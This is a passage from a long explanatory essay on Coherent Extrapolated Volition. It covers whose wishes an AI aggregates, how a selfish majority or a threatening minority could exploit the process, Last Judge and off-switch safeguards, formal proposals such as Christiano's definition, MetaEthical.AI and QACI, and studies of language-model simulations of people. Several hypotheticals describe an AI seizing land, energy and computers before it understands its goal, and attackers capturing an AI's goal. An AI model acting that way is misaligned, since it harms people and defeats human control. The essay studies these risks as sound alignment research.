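Yudkowsky's fullest argument for counting everyone is a story about al-Qaeda, which Leibo and colleagues retell. When people asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda wrote an AI, he answered that it would cover the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. For his argument, he imagines far more capable terrorists who have solved the technical problems of Friendly AI and still want to destroy Israel and the United States. But they know they are not wise, and they fear ruining the future of Islam by mistake.

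One of them asks what advice would stop an atheist American Jew from ruining it if he were building the machine. A colleague suggests telling him to study the Qur'an and do what he thinks it says. The others reject this because he would never take the advice, and might misread the book if he did. They need advice that would rescue someone from deep errors he doesn't know he is making, and a reason for him to accept it. The best reason they have is that he would want them to follow the same advice.

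Yudkowsky then asks what these terrorists would advise *him* to do. They would tell him not to trust his present self, and to extrapolate an Eliezer who knew more and had grown up further. They would worry that this Eliezer still carried too many of his old mistakes, so they would want other people included. He would refuse to include only Muslims, just as they would refuse to include only Americans, so they would have to suggest including the whole world. Since only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, they would also ask him to extrapolate to medium distance, hoping this would win over the rest.

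This is a good argument against counting only your own side, but it doesn't establish that everyone should have equal weight. A reader's comment on Arbital lists other rules that somebody might defend. Bob would count every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate, while Carol, who is rich, would weight people by their present influence. Dennis would include everyone who has ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, would include future generations. None of these rules mentions its proposer by name, and a rich terrorist and a rich atheist might each be willing to recommend Carol's rule to the other.

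The same comment points out that equal weight is an odd way to prevent a fight over AI. The natural rule for that purpose is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to fight, but equal weight would take influence away from nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved. Under equal weight, a country of 10 million people that expected to build the first superintelligence would give up almost complete control in exchange for about 0.125% of the influence.

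Yudkowsky had limited the argument to projects cautious enough to fear their own mistakes and unwilling to start a fight. He said he didn't know whether such projects would have anything left to fight over. For them, counting everyone may be an acceptable bargain. Giving everyone equal weight requires a further moral premise, that power gives nobody a greater claim. Many people will accept that premise, but they can't derive it from a negotiation between people who might each build the machine. Such a negotiation also gives no say to anyone who can't take part in it.

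### Three decisions before the first vote

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that programmers can't avoid the membership question by letting the AI work out the answer. If an AI is to take its ethics from the combined views of a group, its designers must first decide on standing (whose views count), measurement (how the AI finds out what those views are) and aggregation (how it combines them). People can vote on whether to change these decisions, but someone must already have decided who votes and how. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

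How people's wishes are measured can matter as much as whose wishes are counted. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value future gains and losses compared with present ones. The discount rates in these studies run from −6%, at which the future matters more than the present, to infinity, at which it doesn't matter at all. Some of the variation comes from what was at stake, such as money or health, but much of it seems to come from the method of measurement. Depending on the method, an AI might save for the distant future or spend everything on people alive today.

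Designers can also make such decisions without noticing. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that attempts to align AI with human values tend to rely on combining people's views, often only implicitly.

Yudkowsky conceded that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard. He didn't mind, as long as people ended up in "a Nice Place to Live". But people disagree about what makes a place nice, and a process that leaves someone out at the start may never take their view into account.

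### Infants, the dead and the unborn

Arbital includes infants, even though they can't bargain with anyone, along with uncontacted tribes and any cryonics patients (people frozen after death) whom future medicine could revive. It argues that ignoring powerless people who will live in the resulting world would be a rotten thing to do, that their relatives might object, and that a simple boundary is easier to agree on. Excluding children under 15 would also leave out about a quarter of humanity, according to Baum, who notes that the young differ from their elders on some moral questions, such as the acceptance of gay people.

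An infant's volition is harder to define. Parents expect a six-month-old to become an adult, but the baby has no such wish. Yudkowsky feared that an AI following each individual's wishes too literally would turn babies into enormously capable infants instead of letting them grow up. Some people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease might also lack the mental complexity to want what most people would call a rescue. CEV can help in these cases because parents and other people also have wishes about what happens to these infants and patients. Even so, Yudkowsky thought the right answer was unclear, and that a later civilisation might see nothing wrong with letting the super-infants go their own way.

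Arbital leaves out the dead, on the grounds that if most extrapolated people thought it fair to consult the physicist Leo Szilard, they could add him later, and he can't object to the wait. That is reasonable for someone who died in 1964, but it gives anyone who expects the AI to start next year an incentive to kill their opponents, who would then not be counted. GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, which summarises a later paper by Baum, lists genocide and fertility policy among the ways people might try to change the society whose values an AI adopts. The programmers could remove much of the incentive by fixing the membership list at an earlier date and extrapolating anyone on it who has since been killed, as far as the records allow.

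People who don't yet exist have no vote under CEV, and there may be vastly more of them than of us. Parents' votes protect children fairly well, but people usually care less about distant generations. Baum warns that an AI giving standing only to the living could let them use up resources and leave their descendants with the damage. Extrapolation might correct this, since people who thought longer might care more about their descendants, but the unborn would still depend on the living coming to care.

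Whether some beings ever exist would sometimes also depend on whether the AI gives them standing, as in Baum's example of technologically enhanced "posthumans". If humans' extrapolated wish were to stay as they are, an AI that gave standing only to humans might never allow posthumans to exist. An AI that gave posthumans standing before they existed would have to weigh their supposed desire to exist against the wishes of everyone alive.

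### Animals and digital minds

Yudkowsky wanted to start with the billions of humans alive today and let their extrapolated volition decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees in the next round. Arbital gives three reasons for leaving other mammals out at first. First, including them might be a mistake, and if it isn't, extrapolated humans can add them later. Second, even if people should care about animals' welfare, animals' extrapolated *wishes* might be horrifying, such as a vote to become god-emperors who rule over other suffering animals. Third, people disagree about animals, so anyone who wants to protect them should use some of their own influence to do so.

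Arbital acknowledges that the AI's builders could also use the first two reasons for excluding animals to exclude everyone but themselves, since other people's wishes might also be horrifying and the builders' extrapolated selves could add everyone else later if that was right. The case for excluding animals therefore rests mainly on the third reason, that animals don't fund the project, permit it or get angry when someone excludes them. But infants don't do these things either, and Arbital includes them partly because they will live in the world that the AI shapes, which is also true of many animals.

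Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, a proposal from 2023, would count the wishes of every being that can feel. The argument for it begins with a hypothetical CEV that extrapolates only men's wishes. After enough reflection, these men might come to care about women as much as about themselves, but few women would want to rely on that. Animals have even less reason to rely on human goodwill, given how people treat them on factory farms. Digital minds, conscious beings that run on computers, could be at the greatest risk because someone could easily copy them in enormous numbers, perhaps without knowing that they suffered. Under CEV, only human sympathy would protect them, whereas the sentientist version would count their own wish not to suffer.

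New beings would join the base once they existed. If the AI instead aimed to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted, it could create vast numbers of minds with trivial wishes and satisfy those wishes. The sentientist proposal prevents this by letting existing members decide which minds to create, knowing that the newcomers will have a say.

Nonhumans could still outweigh humans by sheer number. There are perhaps 20 quadrillion ants, or about 2.5 million for every human being. If an ant counted for a millionth of a person, ants would outweigh humanity by more than two to one. A defender of the proposal can discount each creature by how likely it is to be conscious and how much it can suffer, but then who controls the future depends on the designers' estimates. Digital minds make the problem worse because they can copy themselves. If one digital mind and all its copies copied themselves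 every hour, they would outnumber humanity in 33 hours. Baum sees no comfortable answer, because excluding such minds on the grounds that they would win the vote resembles apartheid, and including them could hand them control.

Another reply is that trying to include all sentient beings might leave animals worse off, because people who strongly prefer a humans-only version might fight the attempt. An imperfect attempt might also create huge numbers of digital minds and then fail to recognise their suffering. Defenders of the sentientist proposal accept both points and claim only that there are strong moral reasons for it, which other reasons might outweigh.

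The proposal is right that a vote among humans is a poor safeguard for beings whose suffering benefits humans, but that doesn't mean every such being needs a vote. Designers could have the AI protect animals from severe suffering without counting the animals' extrapolated wishes about the future. However, that protection would be a built-in right, and Yudkowsky wouldn't write one into CEV even for people.

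### A selfish majority

Yudkowsky worried that only 20% of people might be nice, or become nice when extrapolated. The selfish 80% wouldn't vote to make themselves miserable, but they might adopt a rule letting owners of computing power do whatever they like with it, including creating innocent beings and torturing them. The 80% would lose nothing under this rule. They might also rewrite the process to include only themselves, or make sure the other 20% grew up selfish too.

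He called this a real possibility. It is less likely if the AI weighs the strength of people's wishes instead of counting people. In the earlier toy calculation, where support must be at least twice the opposition, a fifth of humanity that cared as much as possible could block a rule unless the other four-fifths cared at least half as much. Most selfish people probably care very little about being allowed to torture anyone, though they may care a good deal about doing what they like with their own computers. Weighing strength would not protect the minority in Arbital's version of the problem, in which 90% of people enjoy being god-emperors over artificial slaves so much that they outweigh even a passionate minority.

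Yudkowsky doubted that people were this bad, because the wish to be a better person seemed to him to exist in every culture. But he called his evidence for this worthless, since history books record more interviews with remarkable people than with ordinary ones. He replied to those who think humans are rotten that they must be judging humans against a better standard, which came from a human mind. CEV is meant to extract and extrapolate that standard. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks nothing good can come from humans, but it doesn't help if only a fifth of humans hold the better standard.

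He still refused to adjust the process to prevent this outcome. He argued that adjustments add complexity and opportunities for error, and may exclude something that makes more sense than the programmers realise. Programmers who keep adjusting CEV until it produces the result they want might as well abandon it. They may decline to run it, or have a Last Judge reject the result, but they may not change the process to get a different result.

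Arbital later suggested a compromise. The AI first extrapolates everyone's volition. It then extrapolates the volitions of only the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contribution, to decide whether to approve or reject the first result. They can't amend it, and they judge only whether it is too horrible to allow, not whether they would prefer something else. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out any part of a person's volition that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if given unchecked power. The contributors vote on this second result, and if they reject it too, the AI shuts down.

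Leaving out the selfish parts is fair in a sense, because someone who thinks the powerful may ignore everyone else has little reason to complain about being ignored by them. It is also safer than most exclusions, because the people who remain care about those they have excluded. But the plan gives the builders a veto that nobody else has. It also works only if the builders are better than the public, because if 90% of humanity is selfish and the builders are typical, they will approve the slavery.

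### A minority with a terrible threat

A small minority can also endanger everyone else. In Bostrom's original version of the parliament, one delegate would be chosen at random to become dictator if the talks failed. Thomas Cederborg, a critic of CEV, pointed out that this gives enormous power to anyone who truly wants to create a hell for others.

Suppose that 1% of delegates want this, that any of the others would create a heaven for all if they became dictator, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 and getting nothing is worth 0, then a breakdown in the talks is worth this much to an ordinary delegate:

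$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01$$

Ordinary delegates would therefore rather get nothing than let the talks fail. The 1% could demand every resource in the universe in return for not building hell, and the other 99% would have reason to agree.

The threat disappears if failure to agree leaves things as they are, because then the 1% gain no power by refusing. But that default favours people who are already well off, like the villagers who have fenced off the spring. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that the random dictator was an unacceptable default. He wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a flaw, potentially including himself, wasn't smart enough to implement CEV.

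### Why there is no bill of rights

Yudkowsky opposed the obvious protection against both dangers, which is a list of things that the AI may never do to anyone. A reader, Christian Rovner, told him he was uncomfortable with a process that could let 80% of people disenfranchise the rest. Yudkowsky replied that the discomfort came from Rovner's sense that some rights are inalienable whatever anyone thinks of them. He argued that an AI can learn of such a right only from people who perceive it, so if most of extrapolated humanity doesn't, enforcing the right gives a minority power over everyone else. He also wouldn't want the al-Qaeda programmers to write in their own list, and they would object if he wrote in his.

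He also didn't trust himself to get the list right, and guessed that at least three of any ten rights he wrote down would be wrong. If each right independently had a 70% chance of being correct, the chance of getting all ten right would be less than 3%. He expected extrapolated humanity to write a bill of rights into the successor to the initial dynamic, perhaps one that would bind all later generations. He also expected people to say afterwards that those rights should never have been up for a vote.

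These are good reasons to avoid a long list, but weaker reasons to avoid a very short one. One right is much more likely to be correct than ten are. The al-Qaeda programmers also wouldn't reject every right. They and the atheist could each advise the other not to create innocent beings in order to torture them, without favouring his own side. Programmers would still have to define "innocent" and "torture" for a superintelligence, and a bad definition might do permanent damage. They could let a very large majority amend the rule, which would then still stop Yudkowsky's 80%, but not a majority large enough to change it.

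### One wish per person

Rovner then suggested that a minority's rights should have power only over the minority itself. Yudkowsky pointed out that this amounts to an AI that follows each person's volition separately. He had once been this kind of libertarian himself, opposing even the slightest effect on a person without their consent. He had since become unsure, partly because removing all such effects would remove much of human life, including some of the good parts.

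Yudkowsky was unsure, so he wanted to start with a collective process, which could later become an individual one, whereas an individual process could not become collective. He said he would have preferred the individual version if only that one could be converted later. When Rovner protested that libertarians don't impose their views on others, Yudkowsky told him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind.

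The asymmetry is less absolute than this suggests. People with separate processes could agree to pool them, and billions might do so. They couldn't bind anyone who refused, but a libertarian would say that is the purpose of having separate processes. Programmers could also let a 99% majority change the rules of an individual process. That would make it a collective process with a very high threshold, so the choice is how large a majority must be to overrule everyone else.

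A collective process can become an individual one only if enough people want it to. Yudkowsky wrote that if he was wrong to subject infants to the majority's wishes, the majority would correct him "with no harm done". Libertarians fear a majority that doesn't correct him. If 80% of people vote to exclude the other 20%, the decision is irreversible for the 20%, even if humanity as a whole could still change its mind.

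The infants are the best reason to accept this risk. If an AI gave each baby its own process and followed it literally, no parent could step in, and the babies might never become people who could regret it. Adults who disagree with the majority can already say what they want, so a process could leave infants to the collective and still guarantee adults a right to opt out. Yudkowsky would have counted that guarantee as another built-in right. He admitted that if libertarianism is correct, his design is wrong even after allowing for the asymmetry. He thought that even if he later turned out to be among the 5% of people whose philosophy led to pure libertarianism, and had thrown away the one chance to free humanity, that would still be better than being dead.

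## Whether Coherent Extrapolated Volition could be built, checked and stopped

CEV spares its programmers from writing down what humanity wants, but they still have to write the initial dynamic, the process that finds out.

### A process that can replace itself

Yudkowsky wanted programmers to define volition well enough, even if imperfectly, to ask what procedure people would want for extrapolating it. He then broadened the question to what the code of a Friendly AI should look like, and finally to the instruction "Write a piece of code that humanity wants to run", which might not produce an AI at all.

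An AI can't work out what humanity wants until someone defines "wants" precisely enough to compute. Programmers could spend years testing and adjusting that first definition, and the extrapolation process could make obvious improvements to itself before trying a complete rewrite. Yudkowsky compared this to an AI that starts out just clever enough to improve its own code. A first definition that gives too little weight to people with calm convictions can still work if extrapolated humanity notices the error and corrects it. If the definition leaves those people out altogether, the extrapolation may include nobody who would object to the error.

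In his June 2004 mailing-list reply, Yudkowsky explained that replacement needs no special escape clause because the decisions in which the AI approximates extrapolated humanity include decisions about its own code. If people would rather the AI had different code, an AI that approximates them well will write it.

He thought the same design would handle some stranger possibilities. If human moral judgement depended on a power of carbon atoms that silicon can't match, the AI would find that it couldn't predict people, and the attempt would fail early and harmlessly. The attempt would also fail if the AI could predict people but found that they didn't want a machine without a soul to do so. But an AI with a bad model of people might not notice the errors. It could conclude that people wanted a replacement they would hate, and the replacement might lack the original safeguards.

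A starting process, or "initial dynamic", also needs different qualities from a lasting government, though Yudkowsky at first confused the two in his essay. Rules that keep the background laws of life few and understandable matter only if people choose to keep living under CEV. His design required that a decent initial dynamic be able to work out such rules itself.

This distinction answers some criticisms of CEV. The criticism that permanent life under a machine's supervision would be stifling is an objection to a government, which extrapolated humanity could end if it agreed. The distinction doesn't answer someone who thinks the programmers have chosen the wrong meaning of "wiser", because that criticism is about the starting process, which has to be good enough from the first day.

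### Different starts, different ends

Two reasonable starting definitions may not lead to the same place. Let $R(d)$ be the definition of volition that humanity would choose if the AI extrapolated it using definition $d$. The rewriting stops at a definition $d^*$ that people would choose again:

$$R(d^*) = d^*$$

There may be several such definitions. In an invented example, the AI gives weight $w$ to strong emotion and $1-w$ to settled conviction when it measures how much people care. If $w$ is above one half, passionate people have the advantage and use it to raise $w$ further. If it is below one half, people with settled convictions lower it. One rule that behaves this way is

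$$w_{n+1} = 3w_n^2 - 2w_n^3$$

A team that starts at 0.55 reaches about 0.575 after one round and 0.611 after two, and ends up near 1, while a team that starts at 0.45 ends up near 0. The two teams began with a small difference over a technical setting, and humanity would endorse either result by the standard it had reached.

Yudkowsky suggested that the AI could survey the possible starting and final definitions, predict what humane philosophers would think of them, and see whether one was obviously best. If several remained, he would accept any that gave people a good place to live. He pointed out that chance events, such as a bird chirping outside the programmers' window, might also change the distant future. He had started thinking about volition when he read Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*.

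The comparison with the bird is fair only while nobody knows where each start leads. If the programmers could calculate that 0.55 leads to rule by the passionate, they would be choosing the outcome when they chose the start. The survey doesn't remove this problem, because someone must decide which philosophers count as humane, and different starting definitions might favour different ones. The survey would still be useful, because the programmers could stop worrying about their choice if nearly all reasonable starts led to the same result, and would have a good reason to wait if the results varied widely.

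### The Last Judge

An AI that finds humanity's wishes too chaotic to extrapolate is supposed to halt, but this safeguard works only if the AI notices the failure. Yudkowsky's broader rule was to trust nothing until you see it work better than you do, and he warned that parts which work separately may not work together. Before starting CEV irrevocably, programmers should verify that the AI is significantly better than they are at checking whether a Friendly AI works sensibly.

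They might also appoint a Last Judge, someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no but could not ask for changes. Yudkowsky was unsure whether a finished theory of Friendly AI would call for one, and expected the job to be hard to set up safely.

One difficulty is deciding whether people of one era should be able to veto the future. Yudkowsky imagined showing America in 2000 to people from 1800. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was worth it if it led to that. He thought even a very good future was guaranteed to contain something that would horrify people today. Perhaps humanity would abandon private property, or move everyone's mind into a computer whether or not they wanted it.

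A judge's horror is therefore weak evidence that an outcome is bad. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of the outcomes a judge might see are good. The judge rejects 95% of the bad ones, but also half of the good ones because they are so strange. Then the chance that an outcome is bad, given that the judge rejects it, is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.95}{0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.50} \approx 17\%$$

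Most rejections would be mistakes, but only about 1% of the outcomes the judge approved would be bad, compared with 10% before the check. This is a good trade if humanity can safely try again after a rejection, but not if a careless project builds its own superintelligence in the meantime.

A present-day judge can recognise some disasters without much wisdom. Even someone from 1800 would have rejected a solar system full of paperclips. It is harder to judge cases like Yudkowsky's example, in which the AI has allowed infants to develop into something other than human adults. The judge sees weeping parents and reads sage philosophical arguments defending the result. Those arguments might come from people wiser than the judge, or they might be clever excuses. A wiser judge could tell the difference, but if the AI made the judge wiser, it would be using the same definition of "wiser" that the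 judge was supposed to check.

Discussing distant extrapolations, Yudkowsky said he could imagine turning the world over to a volition he couldn't understand, but he would want a comprehensible reason for doing so. This suggests a way to make the judge's task easier. The judge might examine the reasons for trusting the process, just as a patient who can't follow an operation can ask about the surgeon's record. But CEV has no record at the scale that matters, so the judge would have to rely on tests with much smaller changes.

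### Off switches and repeated attempts

Yudkowsky would let the programmers halt the AI, or vote to halt it, but not adjust it while it runs ("Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not"). He thought that halting it would leave humanity no worse off than before, while adjusting a running CEV would amount to taking over the world. The programmers would lose the off switch once they made a final decision and started the AI irrevocably. From then on, only extrapolated humanity could stop it.

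Programmers who can reject one version after another can steer the outcome by continuing until they find one they like. Yudkowsky would allow about three tries (1.6 bits of influence) and thought people should be extremely reluctant to look through sixteen (4 bits). If the first attempt failed, he wanted the programmers to rethink their whole strategy before trying again. They might then extrapolate an idealised generic human, perhaps with an initial push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people.

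The count of bits understates the programmers' influence because it measures how many options they have, not how much the options differ. With three options, switching from actual humanity to an imaginary civilisation of nice people counts as at most 1.6 bits, even though it takes the decision away from everyone alive. The count also leaves out the programmers' freedom in drawing up the options.

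Another reason to limit the attempts is that the judge might mistakenly approve a bad outcome on each one. If every attempt produces a bad outcome and the judge misses 5% of bad outcomes, the chance of approving one is 14% over three attempts and 56% over sixteen.

### Writing the process down

These safeguards matter only if someone can build the process. Yudkowsky's essay describes what he wanted but not how to do it. He thought that anyone who tried to extrapolate volition with an ordinary computer program would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless", and that programmers would have to teach the task to a generally intelligent AI. He also acknowledged that some problems he was still working on might be impossible or ill-defined. Goertzel thought CAV had an advantage because researchers could prototype it.

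Others have since tried to state an exact goal that refers to what humans would conclude under better conditions. Such a goal can be exact even if nobody can compute it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares one of these attempts to the number of primes less than $2^{2^{100}}$. Nobody will ever count them, but mathematicians can estimate that about one number in $10^{30}$ in that range is prime. A superintelligence might likewise make good estimates of what people would decide without working out the whole process.

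### A brain and an unlimited computer

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), Paul Christiano offered what he believed was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He wanted something definite enough for people to criticise, and did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI. His shorter introduction, *formalizing value extrapolation*, warns that nobody would want to run an AI with the values he lays out.

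The definition has two parts. $H$ is a mathematical model of one person's brain, which the definition picks out as the model that explains a set of brain-imaging data. $T$ is an idealised computer with no limits on time or memory. The definition imagines $H$ using $T$ for as long as it takes to decide what should be done, and then returning a number:

$$U = \text{the number that } H \text{ returns after working with } T$$

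The AI tries to make this number high. Its behavior can affect the number even though the process is imaginary, because the person inside the process can use the unlimited computer to simulate our world, including the AI, and can return a high number if the AI behaves well. The AI therefore has a reason to do what it expects this person to approve of.

Christiano expected the person to begin by making a pleasant place to work and creating a community of colleagues, perhaps from simulated copies of people. They could then take as long as they needed to think about ethics. The programmers don't have to define wisdom or moral growth, because these people can work out what those mean. *extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that this formalises how to outsource the problem safely, but leaves simulated humans to do the actual extrapolation.

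Handing over the work might be acceptable if the people could do it. Readers of Christiano's introduction doubted that one person could organise a society of simulated minds while keeping both the society's values and their own from drifting. The person might create an attractive companion, or find some easier pleasure, and never work on ethics. Christiano noticed that someone who realised they were hypothetical might also change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter, and then decide that the AI should benefit them instead of us.

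The AI also has to understand its goal well enough to act on it. Christiano hoped that an AI as clever as people would reach conclusions that people find obvious, such as that $U$ would be low if it tortured anyone. One reader replied by imagining that the programmers give the AI only a cryptographic hash of the brain data, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. The definition still refers to the same brain, and humans can still tell that its owner would oppose torture, but the AI can't work this out from the definition. Someone suggested that the AI could learn from humans' understanding of one another, or ask them. The reader then wondered what it would ask, since nobody knows how to formalise "torture".

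The early period is also dangerous, because the AI knows that it has a goal but not what the goal requires. Land, energy and computers are useful for almost any goal, so the AI might seize them to calculate $U$ and learn only afterwards that $U$ depends on leaving people alone.

### A program for finding people's values

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI is an attempt to work out more of the philosophy in the definition itself. In *formal metaethics and metasemantics for AI alignment*, Ku describes it as an ethical goal function written in setlX, a programming language based on set theory. The program assumes unlimited computation and a complete causal model of the world and of every adult human brain in it.

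The program first searches for the decision process each brain carries out. A candidate must match the brain's causal structure, explain its behaviour compactly and, where possible, portray the person as reasonable. The program then assigns meanings to the brain's concepts, starting with sensations and building up more complicated ideas from logical and causal relations. Finally, it combines the values of many future selves the person might develop into. It gives more weight to futures that better satisfy the person's own standards for making decisions, provided that they don't distort the person's values in unrelated ways.

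This would give weight to both of Maria's idealised selves, whose wishes about her brother's fraud differ with the order in which the AI improves her. CEV would treat their disagreement as spread. Weighting both selves would give the program an answer more often, but it would be open to Goertzel's complaint that a choice of weights can determine what a person "really" wants.

Ku says she knows of only one part of the program that no computer could calculate exactly, the measure of how compact an explanation is, and that an approximation could replace it. The rest is computable in principle but would take far too long to run, because the program considers how each brain would respond to every possible input. Inputs only 100 bits long, about enough for a dozen letters, would have more than $10^{30}$ possible values. A machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about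 40,000 years for one brain. Ku has written automated tests for about 42% of the procedures, mostly the easier ones, because code meant for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one.

Apart from computing power, one obstacle is that Ku's theory of morality may be wrong, and the AI may then apply it perfectly to everyone. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* preferred Christiano's design because it takes less of a stand on what morality is. The commenter also suspected that people's moral views depend much more on the competition for status around them than on any fundamental standards of their own. Many people may want to keep their moral opinions fixed because they would lose friends by changing them. An AI that respects their standards for making decisions would have to determine whether this wish is one of those standards or merely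 a result of social pressure.

### Asking a different question

QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval", avoids describing a brain. *the QACI alignment plan table of contents* lists it among possible implementations of CEV. The mathematics in Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal* starts with a file on a real computer that contains a question, and with an answer that appears later. The AI's goal refers to the answer that would have appeared if the file had contained a different question, such as one asking for a good way to score the AI's possible actions.

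The mathematics has to find the file without anyone pointing to it. It considers all possible computational universes and searches for a pair of functions. One function, $f$, separates a state of the world $\omega$ into the original question $q$ and everything else, $\tau$. The other, $g$, puts everything back together with a new question $q'$:

$$f(\omega) = (q, \tau), \qquad g(q', \tau) = \omega'$$

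The altered world $\omega'$ then evolves under the laws of physics to produce the answer. People contribute to that answer simply because they are part of $\omega'$. The definition favours simple, fast functions and altered worlds that share as much of their past as possible with the original. Each answer carries a signature that takes a lot of computation to calculate, to help the AI recognise the right answer. Leake and Persson provisionally set the signature's length at $2^{31}$ bits, or about 268 megabytes.

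An answer can also be a formula containing further questions, so a short interval could be repeated to support a long period of thought. If each interval lasted a day, a century of reflection would take about 36,500 questions. But the same people would start over each day, knowing about earlier days only what they read in the question file. They would need to keep excellent notes, and an early mistake might affect every later day.

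The file may be hard to identify. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* says that the functions would return "garbage" in the immense majority of worlds, and expresses hope that the cases where they work will outweigh the noise. Leake and Persson also worry that attackers could capture the AI's goal by creating copies of the file elsewhere. Their definition is meant to prevent this by favouring the nearest matching moment in time. They had not settled how to combine the scores from different hypotheses about the file's location. A simple average might work, or they might need a bargaining rule that makes it harder for the scoring functions to threaten one another.

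Even with a finished definition of this kind, someone would still have to build the AI. Leake and Persson assume a program that can make good guesses about the scores and choose an action accordingly, but building that program is most of the engineering work. Their attempts still weaken the claim that nobody can state such a goal precisely. It is harder to show that a precise goal matches what people would want, or that an AI with limited time would understand the goal before doing damage.

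### People inside the prediction

To predict Fred accurately, an AI might have to simulate him in so much detail that the simulation was conscious. The simulation could then suffer, and switching it off might be killing someone. Simulating eight billion people in this much detail through fifty years of growth, even once, would create 400 billion years of human experience.

Yudkowsky answered that people can imagine one another, at least approximately, without creating another person. A ban on conscious simulations might make the AI's predictions about individuals less accurate, but the AI might still predict humanity as a whole well enough for emergency first aid.

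He was more worried that the ban would bias the results or prevent the extrapolation from getting started. The AI needs to know which simulations are conscious before it can safely predict people in detail, but it may need extrapolated people's judgement to decide what counts as conscious. He told readers to ask him again in a year.

Programmers could avoid this circularity by starting with a strict rule that forbids anything even remotely likely to be a person. The AI might then use crude predictions to decide whether to relax the rule. These predictions could be less accurate for unusual people, because the simplest models might leave out what makes them unusual. Purely mathematical definitions such as Christiano's don't avoid the problem either. They don't require the AI to run the imaginary process, but it might still run parts of it to improve its estimates.

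### What language models change

Yudkowsky wondered whether "extremely gross modeling from a tiny information base" might predict some of what people want. Language models have made this testable. They learn from text, so a researcher can try to imitate someone's answers without scanning their brain.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built simulations of more than 1,000 real Americans. An AI interviewer talked to each person for two hours, and the model used the transcript to predict how they would answer surveys and behave in experiments. Two weeks later, participants answered again, which showed how consistent they were with themselves. The researchers could then calculate

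$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{the model's accuracy}}{\text{the person's own consistency}}$$

*Identity from the Outside* (2026) gives a normalised accuracy of 85% for simulations of 1,052 people on a large social survey, compared with about 70% for simulations given only demographic details. This score is the share of a person's answers that the model matched, divided by the share that the person repeated two weeks later. If someone repeated 80% of their own answers, a score of 85% would mean that the model matched 68%.

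A larger dataset, Twin-2K-500, covers 2,058 Americans. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), it includes personality and cognitive tests, questions about economic preferences and a pricing study. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the dataset's basic simulations reached 71.7% accuracy, which is 87.7% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers. The simulations reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects the researchers checked.

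These scores look less impressive next to simpler methods. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), simulations given rich personal data scored 0.748 out of a perfect 1, simulations given only demographic details scored 0.746, and random guessing scored 0.629. The difference between the two kinds of simulation was not statistically significant. The 15-point gain from interviews in Park and colleagues' work shows that personal information can help. But *Funhouse Mirrors* tested how well the simulations carried over to different kinds of questions, and CEV would need them to carry over much further.

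A model can also be accurate on average but wrong about unusual people. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could infer people's personalities from their writing, and found that many predictions stayed close to what is typical of the population. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though only for some traits. If most people score near 3 out of 5 for anxiety, a model that always guesses 3 will have a small average error but will be badly wrong about someone who scores 1. An AI that used such a model to look for agreement would underestimate the minorities whose opposition CEV is supposed to count.

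More capable models may not fix this automatically. *Synthetic Personalities* cites results from Psych-201, a benchmark of human behaviour, showing that training a raw language model to be an assistant makes it less like people. Telling such an assistant to play a particular person did not improve its predictions about individuals.

Even a perfect score would not show that a model can extrapolate, because these studies reward it for giving the answer that a person gives now or will give in two weeks. CEV matters most where someone would change their mind. A perfect simulation of Fred would repeat his rationalisation that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. It would not show what Fred would think if he hated Steve less.

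Researchers could get closer to extrapolation by having models predict how people's opinions change. A model might be given someone's answers from before a weekend of balanced information and discussion, and then predict their answers afterwards. Its predictions would need to be more accurate than assuming that nobody changes their mind. This would test a modest version of "knew more", and long-running surveys could test predictions over decades. But like deliberative polls, these tests would cover only the first steps of an extrapolation.

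### A goal for a later AI

In 2004, Yudkowsky wanted the initial dynamic of a Friendly AI to implement CEV, but warned that he might scrap the idea in 2005. Arbital's later restatement reserves CEV for a second advanced AI, after a more limited system has dealt with the immediate danger.

This order would make the checks more useful. A judge may be able to tell whether an AI has carried out a limited task without causing other harm, even if they can't assess the wisdom of a distant civilisation. If the limited system also prevented careless projects from building a superintelligence, the CEV programmers would be under less pressure to accept a doubtful result. If an attempt failed, they could stop and spend decades finding out why.

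But people would have to choose the limited system's task and direct its work, which would give them the kind of control that Yudkowsky forbade in CEV. They might find reasons to put off the second AI indefinitely, especially if they enjoyed running the first. Yudkowsky's 2023 comment on the random-dictator flaw suggests why he would still accept a delay. If the people best placed to implement CEV can't reliably spot such a mistake, they are not ready to start a process that nobody outside it can stop.

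## How Coherent Aggregated Volition searches for shared goals

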